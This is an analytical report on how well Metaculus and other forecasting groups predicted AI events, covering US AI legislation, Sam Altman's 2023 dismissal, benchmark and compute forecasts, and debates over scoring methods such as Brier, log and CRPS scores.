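The Trump administration has since put more pressure on AI companies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in October, and by 4 December it had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford also write that a bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If so, companies may already feel that they need permission. The task force's deadline still doesn't meet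 the criteria, which require a law or an executive order.

Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Any of them would probably satisfy the criteria if passed, but none had passed, and in September Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two other safety bills.

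On this reading the question has not resolved. It can't resolve as No before the year ends, and a Yes would require a new law or order in the last weeks of December. If the answer is No, the 21% forecast from July will count as accurate, with a Brier score of 0.044. That forecast was easier to make than one in January, because the June order was already public.

### Sam Altman's dismissal

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By late Tuesday the company had agreed in principle to take him back, as Mollman (2023) reported for Fortune.

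The Metaculus question *Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI as CEO before 2026?* drew 179 forecasters and resolved Yes. Their final forecast was 99%, but it may date from after the deal for Altman's return. Their baseline score was only 0.6, which doesn't mean they forecast badly, because the question resolved early and most of its scheduled time counted as zero. If it was due to run to the end of 2025, a week of perfect forecasts would have earned less than one point.

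Early forecasts on other sites were poor. The blog post *Yesterday OpenAI fired its CEO* collected prediction market forecasts from within a day of the dismissal. Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, was the favorite to get the job permanently. The most likely outcome for Altman was founding another company. The forecast on whether he would return within a year was "Probably not", but he was on his way back three days later.

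All these forecasts were about what would happen after the board removed Altman. Metaculus does not appear to have had a question before 17 November on whether the board would remove him. A question on OpenAI's next permanent chief executive opened on 18 November (Metaculus, 2023). On 20 November, with most of OpenAI's staff threatening to leave, RyanBeck (2023) opened three questions on whether the company would shrink to 600, 300 or 100 employees by the new year. All three resolved as No. On the commercial exchange Kalshi, trading in *OpenAI new CEO by December 2024?* (2023) did not begin until the afternoon of 20 November, and it ended less than 42 hours later.

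Similarly, there was no reason to write Metaculus' *Will Greg Brockman return to OpenAI following his leave of absence?* until Brockman, OpenAI's president, went on leave in August 2024. Its 20 forecasters gave a 52% chance that he would return, close to even odds. He returned in November.

On 25 September 2024 Murati resigned along with two research leaders. The next day quinoa (2024) asked in *How many people will step down of OpenAI’s Executives or Board* how many more would leave by 10 October. The question was for the Brown University Forecasting Team, and the "next meeting" in its title was probably the team's own. The median forecast among its 21 forecasters was 0.11, so they expected nobody else to leave. Metaculus annulled the question, probably because "executives" was ambiguous. Many people at OpenAI have senior titles, and careful readers can reach different totals unless the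 rules name the posts that count.

### Events nobody asked about

Some important questions are missing from Metaculus because nobody can write clear rules for them, but a question on Altman's dismissal would have needed only one sentence of rules, and anyone could have checked the answer within minutes. That question was missing because people didn't think of it or thought the dismissal too unlikely to be worth asking about.

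Events that nobody asked about don't count against a crowd's record, so the record looks somewhat better than the crowd's foresight. If Metaculus had asked at the start of 2023 whether Altman would lose his job that year, and the crowd had said 3%, its Brier score would have been 0.94, close to the worst possible. Adding that result to the 64 yes-or-no AI questions that Metaculus staff reviewed would have worsened their average by only about 0.01. The larger practical loss was that OpenAI's customers and investors had no public estimate of the risk. Even 3% might have prompted some of them to ask what the board could do.

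Such gaps are likely when question ideas come from readers, who tend to suggest what is already in the news. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* invited readers to propose any objective outcome that would be known by the end of 2026. The previous contest had more than 4,500 forecasters but only 33 questions, so topics were scarcer than forecasters.

Broad standing questions would help. Someone could ask "Will any of the five leading AI companies replace its chief executive this year?" without foreseeing a change at OpenAI, and forecasters could start from how often large companies change their leaders. Metaculus has some questions of this type about individual people. In November 2025, the Metaculus forecast was 6.5% that Elon Musk would be removed as chief executive of Tesla before 2027.

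But a question about the right kind of event may still not cover the one that happens. The same list included a 25% chance that the head of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet would publicly commit to specific limits on their AI systems' autonomy before 2027. In September 2026 Altman pledged to slow the development of more capable models, and OpenAI then paused training of its most capable ones, as Lau and colleagues report. The question may well resolve as No, because a pause in training is not obviously a limit on autonomy.

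## Forecasts of benchmarks and computing power, and the overall record

A question about a law or a release date gives a single result, often after years. Benchmark questions give results much faster, because a site can ask about ten benchmarks on three dates each and have thirty answers within two years. Studies of Metaculus's accuracy on AI therefore rely heavily on benchmark questions.

### The AI progress tournament

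The largest batch is the 111 questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, on which forecasters competed for prize money. Metaculus had resolved 69 of them by June 2023, when Javier Prieto of Open Philanthropy (2023) finished scoring them. He used the Metaculus prediction from when each question closed. Most Metaculus questions close near the outcome, when forecasting is easier, but these closed at least 120 days before it, and 32 closed more than a year before.

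The average log score was 0.701, where a flat curve over the possible answers scores 0. About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat curve. Date and number questions across all of Metaculus averaged 2.17, so the crowd did much worse than usual on these AI questions.

Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus replied that beating a flat curve 70% of the time is not a bad result. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice beats a flat forecast only two times in three, because 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 each come up less than one time in eleven. He also thought the comparison with the site-wide average was unfair, since most Metaculus questions close much nearer to the outcome. Timing may explain some of the gap, but Prieto found that questions closing almost two years ahead scored no worse than those closing a few months ahead, which suggests that it doesn't explain all of it.

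Over all 69 questions Prieto found no bias towards fast or slow progress. The picture changes when one sorts the outcomes in his data by type:

| Type of question | Questions | More progress than the middle half | Inside the middle half | Less progress than the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Numbers of new AI papers | 17 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Computing power | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
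| Economic indicators | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| All | 69 | 15 | 31 | 23 |

The crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated nearly everything else. These errors roughly cancelled out in the total, so the bottom row is fairly close to the 17, 35 and 17 or so expected from a calibrated crowd. All fifteen outcomes above the middle half were benchmark scores, but they came from only nine benchmarks, because Metaculus asked about most of them for two or three dates.

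The forecasts for COCO, a test of finding objects in pictures, show how the benchmark errors arose. The record stood at about 57.3 points when the question for June 2021 closed, and the middle half of the crowd's forecast ran from 57.32 to 57.61. A new paper came out about a month later, and the answer was 58.70. Prieto saw forecasters move towards "no change" when months passed without a new record on other benchmarks too. The longer trend, however, showed that records usually come in steps.

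The crowd's worst error on computing power was about the price of graphics chips. Its median forecast for January 2022 was 68.8 points of graphics performance per dollar, but the actual figure was 23.2. Prieto blames the price spike after the pandemic, which he attributes to supply problems and cryptocurrency mining.

The median was even further off for the best AI score on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* by February 2023. It was 1.48 million, and the answer was 43,791, which is 34 times lower. Yet this forecast had the fourth-best log score of the 69, because the crowd's curve had two peaks and the answer fell on the lower one, at the bottom of the allowed range. The other peak was near the top of the range, close to the median.

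Prieto doubted that some of the other measures are very informative about AI. The world's 500 fastest supercomputers, the subject of several compute questions, mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months depends on conference deadlines.

The compute question closest to AI has a different problem. It asked for the largest amount of computing used in any training run by February 2023, in petaFLOPS-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The median was 57,278 and the recorded answer was 31,713, so the crowd seems to have guessed too high. However, OpenAI released GPT-4 only a month later and had almost certainly finished the main training run by then. The estimate that Metaculus accepted for Tamay's question, 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, works out as

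2.1 × 10²⁵ / 8.64 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 243,000 petaFLOPS-days

That is four times the crowd's median and well above its 75th percentile of 116,672. The forecast was too high for the runs companies had disclosed, but probably too low for all the runs that had taken place.

### An earlier study, and questions that resolve early

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, studied 64 resolved AI questions in July 2021. He used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's duration to avoid counting forecasts made when the answer was already obvious.

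Forty-one of the questions were about whether some development would happen by a given date. The crowd's probabilities added up to about 17.5 expected developments, but only 11 happened. If the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, a result that low would have had a 2.5% chance. But the questions weren't independent, because progress in AI affects many of them at once. When Dillon repeated the calculation with more sceptical forecasts, those at the 25th percentile of participants, the chance rose to 25%. He called the evidence of over-optimism weak.

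This may be consistent with what Prieto found on benchmarks. Dillon noticed that some developments did not happen because nobody seemed to have tried, or because a team met the technical standard but did not submit the work to a journal, which the rules required. Popular benchmarks have a steady stream of entrants, so this problem is less likely to affect them.

On the 16 questions with numerical answers, the crowd's ranges were far too narrow. Only two outcomes fell in the middle half of the crowd's forecast range. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would do this badly about 0.2% of the time. Progress was faster than the crowd expected on eight questions and slower on eight. The two outcomes that fell in the middle half were both counts of papers on a topic, which can be forecast fairly accurately by extending the past trend.

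Seven of the 41 date questions had resolved, and in five of those seven the event came before the middle half of the crowd's forecast. This is not strong evidence that AI moves faster than forecasters expect, because the count leaves out questions that were still open, including any whose events will come late. For example, a question that opened in 2019 with a median of 2030 could have resolved by 2021 only if the event came very early.

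Dillon's remedy was to include the open questions and ask how many *should* have resolved by July 2021. The crowd had given eleven of them at least a 25% chance of doing so:

| Chance of resolving by July 2021 | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |

Based on the lowest probability in each row, the crowd expected at least 5.75 of the eleven questions to resolve, and four did. The results had seemed to be evidence of surprisingly fast progress, but they are now slight evidence of surprisingly slow progress. According to its comments, one question in the last row perhaps should have resolved too, and counting it would remove most of the difference.

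The same caution applies to *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), a question about the informatics olympiad for school students. It resolved to 3 February 2025, almost ten months earlier than the last median forecast. Because the question's closing date was in 2079, it could hardly have been included in any statistics by now unless AI had won fairly soon.

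### Were the forecasts "near chance"?

In March 2023 a post on the EA Forum argued that Metaculus's community prediction was close to random on AI. It cited Metaculus's track record page, where the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 in the artificial intelligence category, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The community prediction's score across all topics was 0.126. The older Metaculus prediction did much better in the AI category, at 0.168.

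Metaculus replied that the category made up only a small part of its AI questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the community prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus prediction 0.182. These scores are averaged over the whole time each question was open, so near-certain forecasts made at the last minute don't dominate them.

Metaculus then simulated the 64 questions many times, assuming that each came true with exactly the probability the crowd had given it. This perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs, so the actual score is compatible with good calibration. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much about the questions, since someone who says 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated if half of them come true.

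A tougher opponent than the coin is a forecaster who knows only that most questions resolve as No. If a share p of questions come true and the forecaster always says p, the average Brier score is

p × (1 − p)

About 70% of the yes-or-no questions on Metaculus's main feed resolve as No, according to its *FutureEval spring results*. If that held for the AI questions, always forecasting 30% would have scored 0.21, almost exactly the community prediction's score. In the smaller set behind the March 2023 post, 36.5% came true, and always forecasting 36.5% would have scored 0.232. The Metaculus prediction clearly beat these constant forecasts in both sets, while the community prediction roughly tied with them. So "near chance" was too harsh if chance means a coin flip, but Metaculus's reply didn't show that the community could tell likely AI events from unlikely ones.

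Metaculus had better evidence on questions about dates and numbers. On 88 questions, the community prediction had a CRPS of 0.096, against 0.172 for a flat curve. When Metaculus resampled the questions to test whether luck could explain the gap, the community prediction did as badly as the flat curve less than 0.1% of the time. But a flat curve is a weak baseline, because it ignores even the current record on a benchmark, which anyone can look up.

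Those 88 questions included the AI progress tournament, where Prieto's log scores looked poor. The two measures treat a narrow miss very differently. On the COCO question for June 2021, the crowd's median was wrong by only 1.3 points, which CRPS penalises only lightly. But the crowd had put almost no probability on the true answer, so its log score was −2.61. In the discussion under its analysis, Metaculus acknowledged that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst AI questions. The Metaculus prediction made this worse by pushing forecasts towards the extremes, which probably helps to explain why its CRPS, 0.103, was worse than the community prediction's.

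Metaculus has since concentrated on comparing people with bots. In early 2026 it gave bots 297 questions on AI and sixteen other subjects, and also gave a third of those questions to ten professional forecasters. The professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points a question, which was not statistically significant. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The main results pool all the subjects, so they don't update the 2023 figures for AI.

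### Benchmarks since 2022

Later benchmark forecasts didn't consistently show the bias that Prieto found. Jacob Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compared several groups' forecasts for MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level). By 30 June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had published his forecasts in July 2022, and both results fell well inside his range. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts on the same day were similar but a little more optimistic, and he judged them slightly better than his own.

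Forecasters on the rival platform Hypermind had a month longer and did worse. Steinhardt had noted that their median forecast for MMLU was only 72.5%, and the true score was far outside their final range. He acknowledges that two questions are very few. The timing also helped the Metaculus forecasters, because the biggest surprise had already happened by mid-July 2022, when a model called Minerva had just raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50%.

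Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked about the same test with a deadline of 2025. The last median forecast was 95% and the answer was 94.8%, but by then there was little left to forecast. Readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether to count a score of 84.3% that GPT-4 had reached by running computer code. One thought it should count because the text of the Metaculus question didn't exclude it. Another pointed out that a ban on calculators had been in the question's comments since early 2022. Forecasters who read only the question, and not its comments, could have been forecasting a different quantity.

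In 2025 the crowd instead overestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In early 2025 the 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 65.7%, with a middle half of 52% to 78.5%. The best score at the end of the year was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI.

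Forecasters probably made this error because they extrapolated from the results of OpenAI's o3 model. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when the previous record was 2%. When Epoch AI later ran its own tests, o3 solved no more than about 19%, so part of the jump came from a difference in testing.

The 421 people who took the AI Digest's 2025 forecasting survey did better on this benchmark, with a median of 40%. Even those who answered after the o3 announcement were only about 10% too high. Respondents were also close on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, but too low on the cybersecurity test Cybench (62% against an actual 82%) and too high on the programming test SWE-bench Verified (88% against an actual 80.9%). Their largest error was on revenue. Although half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, their median forecast for the combined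 annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved No. In October 2025, the crowd of 292 forecasters had put the chance at 14%, for a Brier score of 0.02. Even that was too high. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI pooled every run of every model it had and found that together they had solved 57% of the problems. It estimated that more runs would still leave the total below 70%.

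The threshold may have been unreachable. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the main part of the benchmark, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If the corrections changed the accepted answer to at least 15% of the problems, a model that solved every problem correctly couldn't have scored above 85% on the old version. One Metaculus participant had guessed an error rate of 10%.

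A newer Metaculus question, *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, asked for a count rather than a percentage. It concerned a list of unsolved research problems and resolved on 1 May 2026 as "1 or fewer". The 118 forecasters had put 29.3% on two and 8.1% on more than two, which leaves about 63% for the right answer.

### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, as Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard at*.

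Metaculus had two questions about when an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad, one limited to publicly available LLMs and the other to open-source AI. In late 2024, the 15 forecasters on *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* had a median forecast of November 2025, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from June 2025 to August 2026. At about the same time, the larger crowd on *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal in the International* (2021) had a median forecast of July 2026, and the middle half of its forecasts began in March 2025.

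July 2025 falls inside both ranges, but neither forecast counts as correct, because Google used a custom research model and OpenAI's model wasn't publicly available either. The open-source question was still unresolved later in 2025, with a median forecast of 15 August 2026. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet that used most of the Metaculus rules but not the open-source condition, so the July result seems to have won it.

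In about July 2025, the probabilities for each year in Metaculus' question group *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) added up to 108.6%.

Forecasters outside Metaculus were far more surprised by the gold medal. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gathered forecasts from 169 people, including experts in AI and other risks and "superforecasters" with strong records on general questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by July 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across this result and three language-model benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

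Metaculus users made their olympiad forecasts in late 2024, two years after the other two groups and after an AI had already reached silver-medal standard, so the comparison doesn't show that they would have beaten those groups. The comparison is fairer on MATH and MMLU, because the forecasts date from the same few months of 2022. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus ahead of both groups on those benchmarks.

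### Thousands of times GPT-4's computing power

Some of Metaculus's compute questions look much further ahead. One asks when somebody will release a model trained with given multiples of GPT-4's computing power. In November 2025 its 21 forecasters had these medians:

| Multiple of GPT-4's compute | Median date | Growth needed since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 31 May 2029 | 4.4 times a year, from GPT-4's release |
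| 1 million | June 2032 | 4.5 times a year |
| 100 million | March 2034 | 14 times a year |

The first step is a factor of 10,000, and each later step is a factor of 100. The first two dates imply steady growth, but the third implies that growth would suddenly triple in the early 2030s, just as training runs became enormously expensive. A few forecasters may expect AI to speed up its own development by then. A simpler possibility is that different people answered each part, as with the American cybersecurity laws, or that some forecasters never checked what their dates implied together.
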